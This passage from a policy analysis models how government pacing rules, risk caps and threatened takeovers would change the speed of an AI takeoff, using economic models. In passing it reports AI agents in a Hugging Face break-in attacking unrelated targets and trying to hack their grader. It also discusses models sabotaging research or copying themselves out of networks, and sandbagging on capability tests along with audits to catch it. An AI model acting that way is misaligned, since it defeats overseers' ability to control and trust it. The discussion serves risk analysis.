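The loss of a competitor might also reduce effort. Lockwood, in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, cites the 60-hour weeks that many people in AI work as a sign of fierce competition. If staff worked less without that competition, $\phi$ would fall. The research share, $x$, could fall too, because companies put so much compute into research partly because they fear being overtaken. Gan calculates how strong the contest between three companies must be to explain the research share in his baseline. He finds that impatience for profit and disregard for the danger each company imposes on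 the others account for less than a tenth of the pressure needed to produce that share, so the contest must account for the rest.

Gan works backwards from an assumed research share, so his result doesn't measure how rivalry affects real companies. In his model, companies without rivals also slow down because they want to avoid a catastrophe, which is closer to deliberate caution than to friction. A government that wanted speed could order a high research share, and a foreign rival might give it a reason to.

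### When AI does the research

The main reply to several of these arguments is that they concern human researchers, while AI agents don't resign, need visas or resent their new employer. jhallard accepts much of this. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks under pressure, but one in which 15 executives supervise automated research looks more like an ordinary defence contractor, which the government knows how to manage. On this view, departures and clearances would matter most before takeoff and in its early months. A few dozen people whose judgement AI can't replace might keep their bargaining power for longer, but jhallard doesn't think anyone knows whether they will.

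Security would still slow research done by AI, because a project would have to guard against the models themselves. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that might sabotage research or copy itself out of the network as a kind of insider threat, and their design confines experiments run by AI to isolated environments. The Apollo researcher expects strict security to limit how much staff can use the newest, not yet trusted models to speed up their work. This limit would have little effect while people were still better researchers than the models, but a large effect during takeoff.

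Gan's equation implies, as a rough estimate, that $\phi$ would be about a fifth lower if the project did its research with a model one tenth of the capability index behind its newest one. In the 18-month baseline, the first tenth of the index takes about six months and the last tenth about ten days. A ten-day security review of each new model would therefore have almost no effect at the start of takeoff, but near the end it would leave the project's AI researchers about a tenth of the index behind.

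## The view that governments would slow takeoff on purpose

Some people, including a few who run AI companies, want governments to slow takeoff deliberately. A government that reviewed each new model before its researchers could use it would also slow takeoff, but as a side effect of keeping secrets. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic said in June 2026 that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development. OpenAI argued the same week that democratic governments, not companies alone, must ultimately set the rules.

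Either company could have slowed down without anyone's permission. The case for a state-led slowdown rests on why companies mostly don't.

### Amodei's case for pacing

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a slower pace of AI development in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says two things convinced him. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. And in the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He worries that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

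Amodei thinks that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Today's models show many of the problems that researchers need to study. He believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

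His plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that this step lets others check what the company does without slowing it down. The second step would need the US government to exempt the companies from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) had warned in June that this law might prevent a coordinated pause.

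Amodei thinks the most effective method is to regulate every leading American developer, because regulation would also cover companies that refuse to cooperate. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), outlines a law with five principles, two of which concern speed. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the first would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. The other would let a qualified agency block the training or release of models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He did not propose values for the thresholds. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

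### Why one company gains little by slowing down

Gan's model helps explain why a company that agreed with Amodei might still keep going at full speed. Three companies go through takeoff, and each chooses a fixed share of its compute to use for research. A catastrophe caused by any of them wipes out the future earnings of all three. They also compete for a prize representing commercial leadership, and finishing earlier improves a company's odds of winning it. A company one year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are tied.

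Delay reduces the danger in this model because safety research continues during it. A year of safety research at the baseline rate cuts the danger at every later capability level to about 36% of what it would have been. Gan defines the value of a month, $V$, as the fall in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. Cumulative hazard is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole takeoff. When all three companies spend half their compute on research, $V$ is 8.3% a month.

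A company that slows down alone removes only its own third of that danger. It also has to wait longer for its earnings and loses some of its chance of winning the prize. It will therefore accept a month of delay only if

$$\frac{V}{N} \ge r + \frac{\kappa(N-1)\pi}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of companies, $r$ is the monthly rate at which they discount future earnings, $\kappa$ measures how much a head start improves a company's odds, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of the industry's total value at the end of takeoff. Gan assumes three companies, a discount rate of 0.25%, a $\kappa$ of 0.075 and a prize share of one half. With these values, $V$ must reach about 8.3% before a company accepts a month of delay, so the race settles at half of compute.

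A common rule would slow all three companies together. One of them would win the prize at any speed, so a month's delay would only make them wait longer for earnings, and it is worthwhile whenever $V$ is above 0.25%. In Gan's calculation, further delay is worthwhile until the companies use just 0.06% of their compute for research. Takeoff then lasts 69 months instead of 18, and the probability of a catastrophe during takeoff falls from 75% to 6%.

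The race is faster because companies compete for the prize and because each bears only part of the danger it adds (the shared-risk effect). Gan removes these causes one at a time. He also repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure he takes from a forecasting group's estimate of the chance that AI takes over by 2100. The table uses his equation to convert research shares into months where he does not give the length.

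| | Takeoff, if full speed carries a 75% risk | Risk of catastrophe | Takeoff, if full speed carries a 25% risk | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% | 18 months | 25% |
| Race without the contest | 55 months | 12% | 33 months | about 10% |
| Race without the shared-risk effect | 37 months | 33% | 37 months | about 8% |
| Common rule | 69 months | 6% | 48 months | 4% |

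Removing either the contest or the shared risk slows the race considerably, because each makes the other stronger. The contest's contribution therefore depends on whether it is removed first or second. At the higher risk, removing it first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between the race and the common rule, and removing it second closes 39%, an average of 65%. At the lower risk, the figures are 69%, 20% and 44%, so shared risk is the slightly larger cause on average, and a policy that only made leadership less valuable would leave much of the problem in place. Halving $\kappa$, for example because customers could easily switch to a later model, would lengthen takeoff to about 29 months at the higher risk.

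### Pledges, publication and audits

Gan finds that if one company cut its research share to 0.06% and its rivals could choose their own, the rivals would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. By his equation, they would finish takeoff in about 20 months, so one company's cut would delay the first completed takeoff by two months. The risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction under a common rule. If the first company cut its share to 5% instead, its rivals would finish in under 19 months.

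A promise by all three companies to slow down would be unstable, since any company that broke it would improve its odds of winning. A state can enforce a slowdown because it can inspect companies and punish those that cheat. A slowdown ordered by the state also avoids the antitrust problem.

Gan finds one other way to slow the race, which is for every company to publish its capability findings immediately. They would all work from the same frontier, so there would be no lead to compete for. Each company's research would speed up everyone's progress and raise everyone's danger in the same proportion, so each company would consider the whole danger when choosing its pace. The companies would slow to the pace of the common rule without being ordered to.

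Gan's model leaves out one way that publication could speed companies up. Real companies that read one another's findings would waste fewer experiments, but in the model the shared frontier advances with the companies' average research share, so publication saves no duplicated work. Gan also notes that companies may publish late or keep some research private, and that foreign rivals could read the published findings.

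The White House accord doesn't slow the race in the model because it doesn't limit the share of compute that companies use for research, and its audits might even speed the race up. Gan considers what would happen if every company raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute. The risk of catastrophe would fall to about 54%, but because research would then be less dangerous, the companies would raise their research share from 50% to 75%, which is all the compute that safety work leaves. They would take the extra compute for both uses from customers, and by Gan's equation, takeoff would shorten to about 16 months.

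### What the model assumes

Nobody has measured most of these inputs. The 75% and the 18 months come from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and Gan makes assumptions about the research share, the size of the prize and how the danger is spread over takeoff. He then chooses $\kappa$ so that three companies spend half their compute on research.

For some inputs, such as a takeoff that would last less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of $\kappa$ produces this result. In a takeoff that short, the same danger falls into fewer months, and a company can reduce its exposure by getting through them quickly. If Gan keeps $\kappa$ at its usual value for a takeoff of 9 or 12 months, companies race harder, spending 95% of their compute on research. The common rule still slows the takeoff to more than five years.

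The calibration also fails if the risk of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. In surveys that Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimate is 5 to 10%. At risks that low, impatience and the shared-risk effect alone push companies past a research share of one half, so the model can't show how much the contest adds. The case for a slowdown is also weaker. At a risk of 10%, a month of delay is worth only 0.63%, though that is still more than the 0.25% the companies lose under a common rule.

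The most important assumption is probably that safety research would progress during a delay. If researchers learned nothing, the delay would only prolong the period in which companies run dangerous models. Gan finds that in this case companies would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

The 69-month figure also depends on compute doubling every six months for nearly six years, which would multiply it by about 2,900. Companies that couldn't use new chips for research would have less reason to buy them. If they bought fewer, a tiny research share would imply a much longer takeoff.

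Gan's common rule maximises the companies' combined profits. A government would also count the harm to the public from a catastrophe, which favours more delay, and the benefits the public loses by waiting for better AI, which favour less. Either way, it would probably not wait 69 months. Gan also calculates the best rule that delays the end of takeoff by no more than a year, which is about the time the AI Futures Project thinks one country could gain by acting alone. Under that rule, companies would spend 7.7% of their compute on research, takeoff would last 30 months, and the risk of catastrophe would still be 47%.

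### Four rules and when they add time

The AI Futures Project ranks its four proposed rules from easiest to hardest to introduce and recommends choosing only one of the second and third.

The first rule is a temporary pause, under which companies would have to leave idle any compute they didn't use to serve outside customers. This makes the rule fairly easy to check. The group thinks the government could impose pacing almost immediately. A pause adds time at whatever capability level it begins, though companies keep accumulating chips. The group sees the pause as a stopgap until the government is ready to let training resume under another rule.

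The second rule sets minimum shares of compute, which in the group's example are 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research. Because this research would be published, auditors wouldn't have to decide which of it really concerns safety. A company that secretly used this compute to improve its models would bear the whole cost and hand the results to its competitors. Gan finds a similar effect when companies publish everything. The group would start with a safety minimum of about 5% and raise it once the details worked. Companies could keep some things secret, such as code that reveals a model's design, but auditors would make sure they published any capability gains.

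The group assumes that published safety work would still help companies improve their models about as much as devoting another 5% of compute to capability research. The minimums leave 5% for capability research, so the effective share is 10%. At that share, Gan's equation gives a takeoff of 28 months if the rule starts on the day the Automated Coder arrives. Nine of the ten extra months fall in the first half of the capability index, because by the second half companies have so many chips that even a tenth of them supports rapid progress.

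The third rule, which lets only models at least nine months old help with AI research, adds more time late in takeoff, when models improve quickly. Gan's equation gives a takeoff of about 25 months if the models companies use in the first nine months are as good at research as the Automated Coder. Real models would be somewhat worse, so takeoff would probably last longer. Amodei's 90-day wait works similarly. If it applied to every model improvement, takeoff would last about 21.5 months.

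| Rule from the start of takeoff | Takeoff length | First half of the index | Second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 15 | 3 |
| Minimum shares, with spillover from safety work | 28 months | 24 | 4 |
| AI research only with models nine months old | 25 months | 19 | 6 |
| 90-day wait before using a new model | 21.5 months | 17 | 4.5 |

The nine-month rule adds fewer months in total than the minimum shares but doubles the length of the second half. It would make companies release models to the public before using them for their own research, which would give society more time to respond. The rule would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

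The fourth rule caps the risk that each company may run. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company causes an irreversible disaster in the coming period, and the government would average their estimates, giving each assessor the same weight for every company. In the group's example, AI has a 75% chance of taking over if companies go at full speed, while the cap reduces this to about 40% and still keeps the United States ahead of China. With three companies, the cap is roughly 1% per company per month. At that rate, the total risk would reach 40% after about 17 months, so a slower takeoff would need a lower cap.

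A risk cap slows companies most when the danger is greatest. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the index. In his baseline, each company's risk averages about 0.8% a month during the first half and about 12% a month during the second. A cap of 1% would affect companies only a little at first but force a drastic slowdown near the end. The cap would also give companies an incentive to make their work safer, since that would let them go faster. A company might choose a less efficient type of model that is easier to monitor, or withdraw a model it had caught misbehaving.

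The AI Futures Project prefers the cap partly because time is more useful late in takeoff, when AI systems could help with safety research and with governing the technology. Early delay is better in one respect, because slower progress leaves competitors with less to steal while companies are bad at protecting their models.

### Halting a single project

A government could avoid supervising several rivals by merging them into one project. In Gan's inequality, $N$ would then be 1, and the term for the contest would disappear because there would be nobody to take the prize from. The project would bear all the danger it adds, so it would choose the same pace as companies under a common rule. If something went wrong, officials could stop the country's most advanced AI research with one order, without having to check whether a competitor was secretly continuing.

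Barnett and Scher (2025) agree with part of this in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on catastrophic risks from AI. They list the ability to apply safeguards centrally as one advantage of a US national project, and racing between companies as a drawback of private development. They still rate the danger of losing control of AI as high in both cases. The national project they describe is meant to win a race against other countries, and they would rather see the world build the means to halt AI development everywhere.

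Even if a national project is easy to stop, officials may be reluctant to stop it, because they would be halting their own programme rather than a private company's, perhaps after promising that it would win. They could also cancel the halt as easily as they had ordered it. Secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to notice that something had gone wrong. Barnett and Scher consider it an open question how such a project could recognise that its strategy was too dangerous. It seems that merging companies removes a reason to rush, and that the project's speed then depends on its purpose.

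### Protecting large companies

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that pacing would create a cartel, because only rich, established developers could afford to comply with heavy regulation. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* applies a more general version of this argument, by the economist George Stigler, to Amodei's plan. Stigler held that industries usually capture the agencies that regulate them and use the rules for their own benefit.

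A law could exempt smaller companies. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a framework that Anthropic published earlier in 2026, in which the rules apply only to developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A startup below these thresholds would be exempt, but a growing competitor that crossed the thresholds would be slowed by the same rules as the leaders. The largest companies could then keep their current ranking for longer than they would without the rules.

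This objection matters less for takeoff speed than for prices or innovation. In Gan's baseline, two racing companies would take almost 28 months, compared with 18 for three, because each has fewer rivals to beat. Regulation that drove out one of the leaders would therefore slow the race further, even if it harmed customers.

### Selective enforcement

Because the risk cap relies on assessors' judgement, the government could use it to punish a company it dislikes. The AI Futures Project considers this a serious weakness, because a company couldn't prove that an assessor's estimate was biased. The Trump administration has already treated one developer differently by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. Minimum shares of compute give officials less discretion. A government could still ignore a favoured company's violations, but records of how the company used its chips would make this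 easier to expose.

Unequal enforcement would also undermine the slowdown. If a rule restrained one company and left two free, the result would be close to Gan's case of unilateral restraint, where takeoff lasts about 20 months.

### Auditors and gaming

All these rules depend on people inside the companies who can tell what the chips are being used for. The New Indian Express compares Amodei's proposed speed limit with the SALT treaties, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles during the Cold War. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one that answers users' questions. This is a serious problem for agreements between countries, but it is easier to solve within one country, because a government can put auditors in the building, protect whistleblowers and impose harsh penalties.

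Companies could still evade the rules. The AI Futures Project worries that under minimum shares a company might sell its models to an outside firm, have that firm generate training data with them and buy the data back. To prevent this, the group would ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' conversations. Companies might also train a model to do badly on capability tests to avoid stricter limits. The group thinks auditors could catch this by giving the model extra training on research tasks, which should reveal hidden abilities. They could also have AI review the company's work for signs that it had trained the model to underperform. The nine-month rule poses a separate difficulty because auditors would have to decide when a model is helping with AI research.

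Estimates of risk are even easier to influence than measurements of compute. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi doubts that anyone could write a requirement for risk reports that a determined company would find hard to game, and notes that tests achieve little unless failing them has consequences. Thezvi adds that the companies that promised outside evaluators employee-like access have not fully provided it, partly to protect their intellectual property. The American Conservative questions the evaluators' independence. It reports that METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in, receives money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic, and that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

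A government that doubted its auditors would do better to begin with the pause or minimum shares. These would slow the dangerous final months less precisely than a good risk cap, but a bad one might hardly slow them at all. The AI Futures Project itself accepts that a poorly run cap could crowd out rules that are harder to game.

### Whether a government would want this

Others think pacing is far too timid. Olle Häggström, who writes about AI risk, compared Amodei's first plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After the November essay, in which Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, Häggström wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that 85 km/h would have been more accurate than 50. In Congress, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to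 ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). An effective ban might let takeoff begin but would limit how far it could go.

The economy gives governments a reason to do much less. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, and that a record one third of the country's wealth is in those same stocks. Requiring companies to give customers a minimum share of compute might not reduce sales at first. In Gan's baseline, customers receive 45% of compute, and the AI Futures Project's rule would raise this to at least 70%. But investors are largely paying for models that companies have yet to build, so a credible speed limit could lower stock prices long before it lowered revenue.

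## The view that developers would race to finish before the state steps in

The anticipation effect could speed up takeoff even when the government aims to slow it. A company may still benefit from progress it makes before the state acts, but could lose the benefit of anything it planned to do afterwards. Similarly, an oil company that fears losing a field has a reason to pump faster from its existing wells, but also a reason not to drill new ones.

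Few people seem to have made this argument about AI developers in detail, but its premises are common. *Soft Nationalization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that Washington's control over developers "will only escalate as frontier capabilities advance". Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in October 2026 that the company must not lose ground to its rivals, according to Inc. Russia, which cites The Information. He also said that almost none of the few proposals for limiting the speed of AI development would work.

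Whether companies would hurry to finish before the state steps in depends on which kind of intervention they expect. The equity stakes that Trump suggested in June might cover OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). The journalist Ackerman calls for a full takeover in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). Altman described one future in which the leading developers merge into a single organisation, and another in which an international agency inspects them.

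### Racing and pacing

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh ask when two companies would hold back without a government forcing them to. Each company chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which stands for how much capability researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a constant speed $g$ between 0 and 1.

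The companies face no risk of disaster while the more capable one stays at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both face a risk, which can grow as the leader's capability gets further ahead of safety. A disaster ends both companies' profits. Until then, a company's own progress raises its profits at rate $\alpha$, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate, $\beta$.

Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither company can gain by changing only its own. In the racing equilibrium, both companies always go at full speed. In the pacing equilibrium, a company that is behind races to catch up, and the leader waits for it unless safety is too far behind. Once the companies are level with each other and at the threshold, both advance at the same speed as safety.

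Which of these equilibria exist depends on the effective hazard, $\lambda$. This is the constant risk of disaster that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly as much as it is under the actual, possibly rising, risk. Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs:

$$(1-g)(\alpha-\beta) \quad \text{and} \quad (1-g)\alpha$$

Racing companies advance faster than safety by $1-g$. When both race, their profits grow faster than under pacing by $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, so if the risk is lower than this, they cannot sustain pacing. A company that slows down alone also falls behind its rival, so its growth drops by $(1-g)\alpha$. If the risk is higher than that, always racing is not an equilibrium, because a company would rather slow down even if its rival never does. Between the two cutoffs, both pacing and always racing are equilibria, and each company's best choice depends on what it expects the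 other to do.

In one of their examples, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 and the effective hazard is 0.9. A company with a small lead can wait at the safety threshold for its rival to catch up. If the rival then slows down too, both stay safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, waiting earns the leader 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 from racing immediately. This small difference is enough to make the leader race.

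### A takeover at an unknown date

Suppose companies think that each month there is the same chance of the state taking them over without compensation, however capable their models are. They would then give less weight to later profits, because the state might take over before those profits arrived. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no government, but by inference the risk of a takeover would act like impatience, because a constant monthly chance of losing everything adds to the rate at which a company discounts the future.

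Impatience favours racing in their model if the risk of disaster grows as the companies get further ahead of safety. The extra profits from a race come early and the worst danger comes late, so impatient companies give the danger less weight. In the example above, the companies' discount rate is 3. Raising it to 5 would lower the effective hazard from 0.9 to about 0.62, and at about 6.5 it would fall below 0.5, where pacing is impossible. The fear of a takeover would therefore have to more than double the companies' impatience to rule out pacing. If the risk were the same at every distance above the threshold, impatience would not affect which of the two equilibria exist.

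Gan's model makes it possible to express the effect in months. In his baseline, a racing company accepts a month of delay only if $V$, the danger the month removes, clears a hurdle of 8.3%. The monthly discount rate of 0.25%, multiplied by the three companies, accounts for 0.75 points of this, and the contest for the prize accounts for about 7.5. A 2% monthly chance of uncompensated takeover, which amounts to about 30% over 18 months, would raise the discount rate to 2.25%. The hurdle then becomes

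$$3 \times 2.25\% + 7.5\% \approx 14.3\%$$

By Gan's equations, $V$ reaches only about 9.2% even when companies put 95% of their compute into research, the most they can after safety work. The companies would therefore use the full 95%, which would shorten takeoff from 18 months to 14.6 and raise the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 81%.

A much smaller fear of takeover would have the same effect, since the hurdle passes 9.2% once the chance of takeover exceeds about a third of a percent a month, or 4% a year. This sensitivity comes partly from the model, in which $V$ rises so slowly above a research share of one half that a small change in incentives causes a large change in behaviour. Real companies would probably respond less, because they need customers to pay for their chips and would have little compute left to serve them if they used 95% of it on research.

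The limit on the research share also limits how much fear of intervention can shorten takeoff. In this example, fear shortens it by only 3.4 months. In a takeoff of a year or less, Gan's companies may already be at the limit, in which case fear would not shorten it at all.

Takeover risk would also speed up companies that had no prize to compete for. Without a prize, the three companies in Gan's model take 55 months to finish, but a 2% monthly chance of takeover would cut this to about 22. If the companies agreed on the most profitable common speed, the same risk would cut their time from 69 months to about 40.

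Compensation would weaken the effect. If the government paid half of what a company was worth, a 2% chance of takeover would add only one percentage point to the discount rate. That would still push Gan's companies to the limit, but full compensation would leave their incentives unchanged. Full compensation is hard to arrange because it would have to cover the company's chance of winning the race, which nobody knows how to price. Some founders may also care more about deciding what the technology does than about money, and no payment would be enough for them.

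This view assumes that a company gains by finishing early. It would gain if the chance of a government takeover stayed the same afterwards, because it would have more months of profit before the state stepped in. But a government might be most eager to take over a company that has just built an AI better than any human expert. If finishing made a takeover certain, the company would have much less reason to hurry.

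### A takeover that follows a breakthrough

Many writers on state control expect it to depend on what AI can do. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the US government may seek greater control as it becomes more aware of AI's importance for national security. *Whether governments will control AGI is important*, another LessWrong post, predicts that security officials will notice the stakes before politicians do, as AI systems "grow visibly more capable".

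If one company's breakthrough led the state to take over all of them, the takeover would resemble the disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because the leading company's progress would cause it and every company would lose its profits. By the same reasoning, a high enough risk of takeover would make racing unprofitable, so expecting the state to step in would slow companies down. They might even pace themselves without being told to.

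This works only if delay makes a takeover less likely. In Fudenberg and Koh's model it does, because the safety threshold keeps rising while the companies wait. The equivalent would be a government that becomes more tolerant over time, perhaps because it has trained inspectors or because evaluators have reassured it about earlier models. Companies would then have a reason to wait until officials accepted capabilities that would alarm them today.

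Officials might instead intervene once a company reached a fixed level of capability, no matter when that happened. If companies knew the level, one might stop just below it, provided it could earn more there than it would get from a government takeover, and takeoff would stall. If nobody knew the level, every advance would risk a takeover, and delaying the advance would not reduce that risk. The fear of a takeover would then have little effect on speed.

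Companies would have a reason to speed up if the risk of a state takeover rose both with capability and with each month they spent at a dangerous level. They might then hurry through the months when officials were alarmed but not yet ready to act, much as the companies Gan describes refuse to slow down when they learn nothing from safety research.

### Reasons to hide progress

Rivals and officials find it hard to respond to progress they can't see. Fudenberg and Koh extend their model by assuming that an internal model becomes public only after a fixed delay, and that it brings neither profit nor risk until then. During a delay of length $L$, a company could race while its rival was still pacing and gain a lead of $L(1-g)$ before the rival noticed. It would keep that lead even if the rival then raced too.

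If the risk of disaster is low, developers cannot sustain pacing, however short the delay. If the risk is moderate, they can sustain it only when the delay is short enough, and if the risk is sufficiently high, they can sustain it even when the delay is long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with the kind of access Amodei proposed could shorten the delay and make pacing easier to sustain.

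If a state takeover depends on how capable a company's AI is, companies have a further reason for secrecy, because officials can react only to what they know about. A company could keep improving its AI without prompting a takeover by using its best model only internally and selling a weaker one. It would lose sales, but during takeoff a new model may be worth more for research than for sale.

AI companies already have more powerful models than the ones they sell. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, says that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release. Amodei has publicly confirmed part of the report. Companies that hold models back for safety aren't necessarily hiding them from the government, but the same practice would make it easy to conceal progress from officials who judged companies by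 their released products.

The possibility of a government takeover may therefore undermine the evaluators who would make pacing easier. An evaluator who reassured one company about another might also tell the government that it was time to step in, so a company afraid of that would have a reason to keep evaluators out or limit what they saw. The government could reduce this problem by promising compensation, or gentler treatment for companies that reported a breakthrough themselves, but it might be difficult to make such promises credible after the disputes of 2026. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) recounts Anthropic's lawsuit over its supply chain designation, which describes an ultimatum with a deadline of 5:01 pm and says the government began cancelling contracts without giving the company notice or a hearing.

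### A government that picks a winner

A government might build its project around whichever company was ahead. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that Washington is already "selecting which vendors participate" in building the AI it will depend on. In Gan's model, choosing the leader in this way would increase the prize for leadership, $\pi$, and perhaps the advantage of a head start, $\kappa$. An increase in either makes companies race harder.

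The next table uses Gan's equations to compare several expectations. In his baseline, the winner's prize is three times what each company would be worth without the prize.

| What companies expect | Hurdle for accepting a month of delay | Research share | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months |
| A 2% monthly chance of takeover without compensation | 14.3% | 95% | 14.6 months |
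| The state triples the winner's prize | 12.0% | 95% | 14.6 months |
| The state takes two thirds of the winner's prize | 4.5% | 8% | 29 months |
| Both the chance of takeover and the loss of two thirds of the prize | 10.5% | 95% | 14.6 months |

A government that wanted to slow companies could therefore promise to take much of the winner's prize, for example by taxing the leader's profits. That would work only if companies didn't also fear losing everything before they finished. In the last row, the fear of an uncompensated takeover speeds companies up more than the smaller prize slows them down, so they race at the maximum speed.

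If the state instead took the same fraction of every company as an equity stake, their speed in the model would stay the same, because each would lose the same fraction of the prize as of the rest of its value. A stake only in the winner would work like the tax and slow the race.

Gan places the prize at the end of takeoff, but a government could choose its partner at any time. Companies that didn't know the date would want to be ahead every month, including the months before the Automated Coder arrives, and would want officials to know it. A company hoping to lead a national project would have a reason to advertise its progress, while a company afraid of a takeover would hide it. Either might exaggerate or understate what its models could do.

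The effect on companies far behind is less clear. They might take greater risks to catch up, or decide they can't win and use their compute to serve customers instead. A state could therefore end the domestic race by choosing a clear leader early, or prolong it by hinting at a choice without making one.

Altman's most extreme scenario would produce a similar race without any state involvement. In it, one developer would gain so much economic power from self-improving AI that it could stop supplying compute to the others, or even shut theirs down. Inc. Russia reports that he mentioned this scenario for completeness. If companies took this possibility seriously, a government promise to prevent it would remove one reason to race.

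### A speed limit that companies see coming

A rule that applied to every company would leave them in business, so they have less to fear from it than from a government takeover. But they may still have a reason to hurry, because the rule would slow their rivals' attempts to catch up. Suppose a small lead would let a company finish takeoff one month before its rivals if all of them worked at full speed. If they all had to work at an effective research share of 10%, as under the AI Futures Project's minimum shares of compute, Gan's equation implies that the same lead would put the company about five weeks ahead. This gives companies a modest incentive to build a lead before the rule takes effect.

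How much a rush would matter depends on how much notice companies get. If they learn at the start of takeoff that the 10% limit will apply later, the effect of rushing is the difference between continuing to use half their compute for research and using 95% until the deadline.

| When the limit takes effect | Takeoff if companies carry on as before | Takeoff if companies rush |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 28 months | 28 months |
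| After 6 months | 26 months | 25 months |
| After 12 months | 23 months | 19 months |

Rushing saves companies little more than a month if they have six months' notice, but with a year's notice it almost cancels the rule's effect, because takeoff would have lasted 18 months without the rule. Companies that expect a law but don't know when it will come have even longer to rush. Ya Libnan points out that eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for pacing, there were no new laws or real enforcement.

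A rule could also weaken any restraint companies already show one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can sustain pacing by each threatening to race forever if the other breaks away. A future law against racing would remove much of this threat, because a company could build a lead shortly before the law took effect, leaving its rivals little time to respond. This too is an inference from the model, and it matters only if companies are already holding back when the law is announced.

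Lawmakers could avoid much of this by limiting how capable models may be, rather than how much research companies may do. Companies that were behind could then catch up while the leader waited, as they do in the pacing equilibrium, so a lead built before the rule would soon lose its value. Ya Libnan reported that Altman and Greg Brockman, the other co-founder still running OpenAI, proposed something similar on 30 November. They want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with developers proving their safeguards before passing each one. A rule like this would still give the leader a reason to understate what its models can do.

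Some companies might slow down as soon as they believed a rule was coming. In Gan's model, companies race partly because they expect their rivals to, so a company that trusted the law to restrain its rivals would be freer to serve more customers or do more safety work in the meantime. A company that wants a law, as Anthropic does, may be less inclined to race before it takes effect, although it would still have to worry about rivals that opposed it.

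### Data centres that nobody builds

The race to finish is about how companies use the chips they already have, but fear of seizure also affects whether they build new data centres. If a data centre would earn a steady income for five years, and the state had a 2% chance each month of seizing it without payment, the owner could expect to keep only about 58% of that income, before discounting. Many projects that looked profitable would no longer be worth building.

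Gan's model doesn't account for fear of a state takeover slowing the growth of compute, because it has compute doubling every six months whatever companies expect. If fear slowed that growth so that compute doubled once a year, his equation would give a takeoff of about 22 months at a research share of one half. If companies also rushed to raise the research share to 95%, takeoff would last 17.6 months. That is about as long as it would have been without any fear of a takeover, because the rush would almost offset the slower growth in compute.

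The balance would depend on when the fear arose. A company can move chips from customers to research within days, but data centres take years to plan and build. If the fear arose just before takeoff, most of the chips for the next year or so would already be on order, and the rush would matter more. If it arose several years earlier, the loss of investment would have time to build up. That would delay the Automated Coder and leave companies with less compute when takeoff began.

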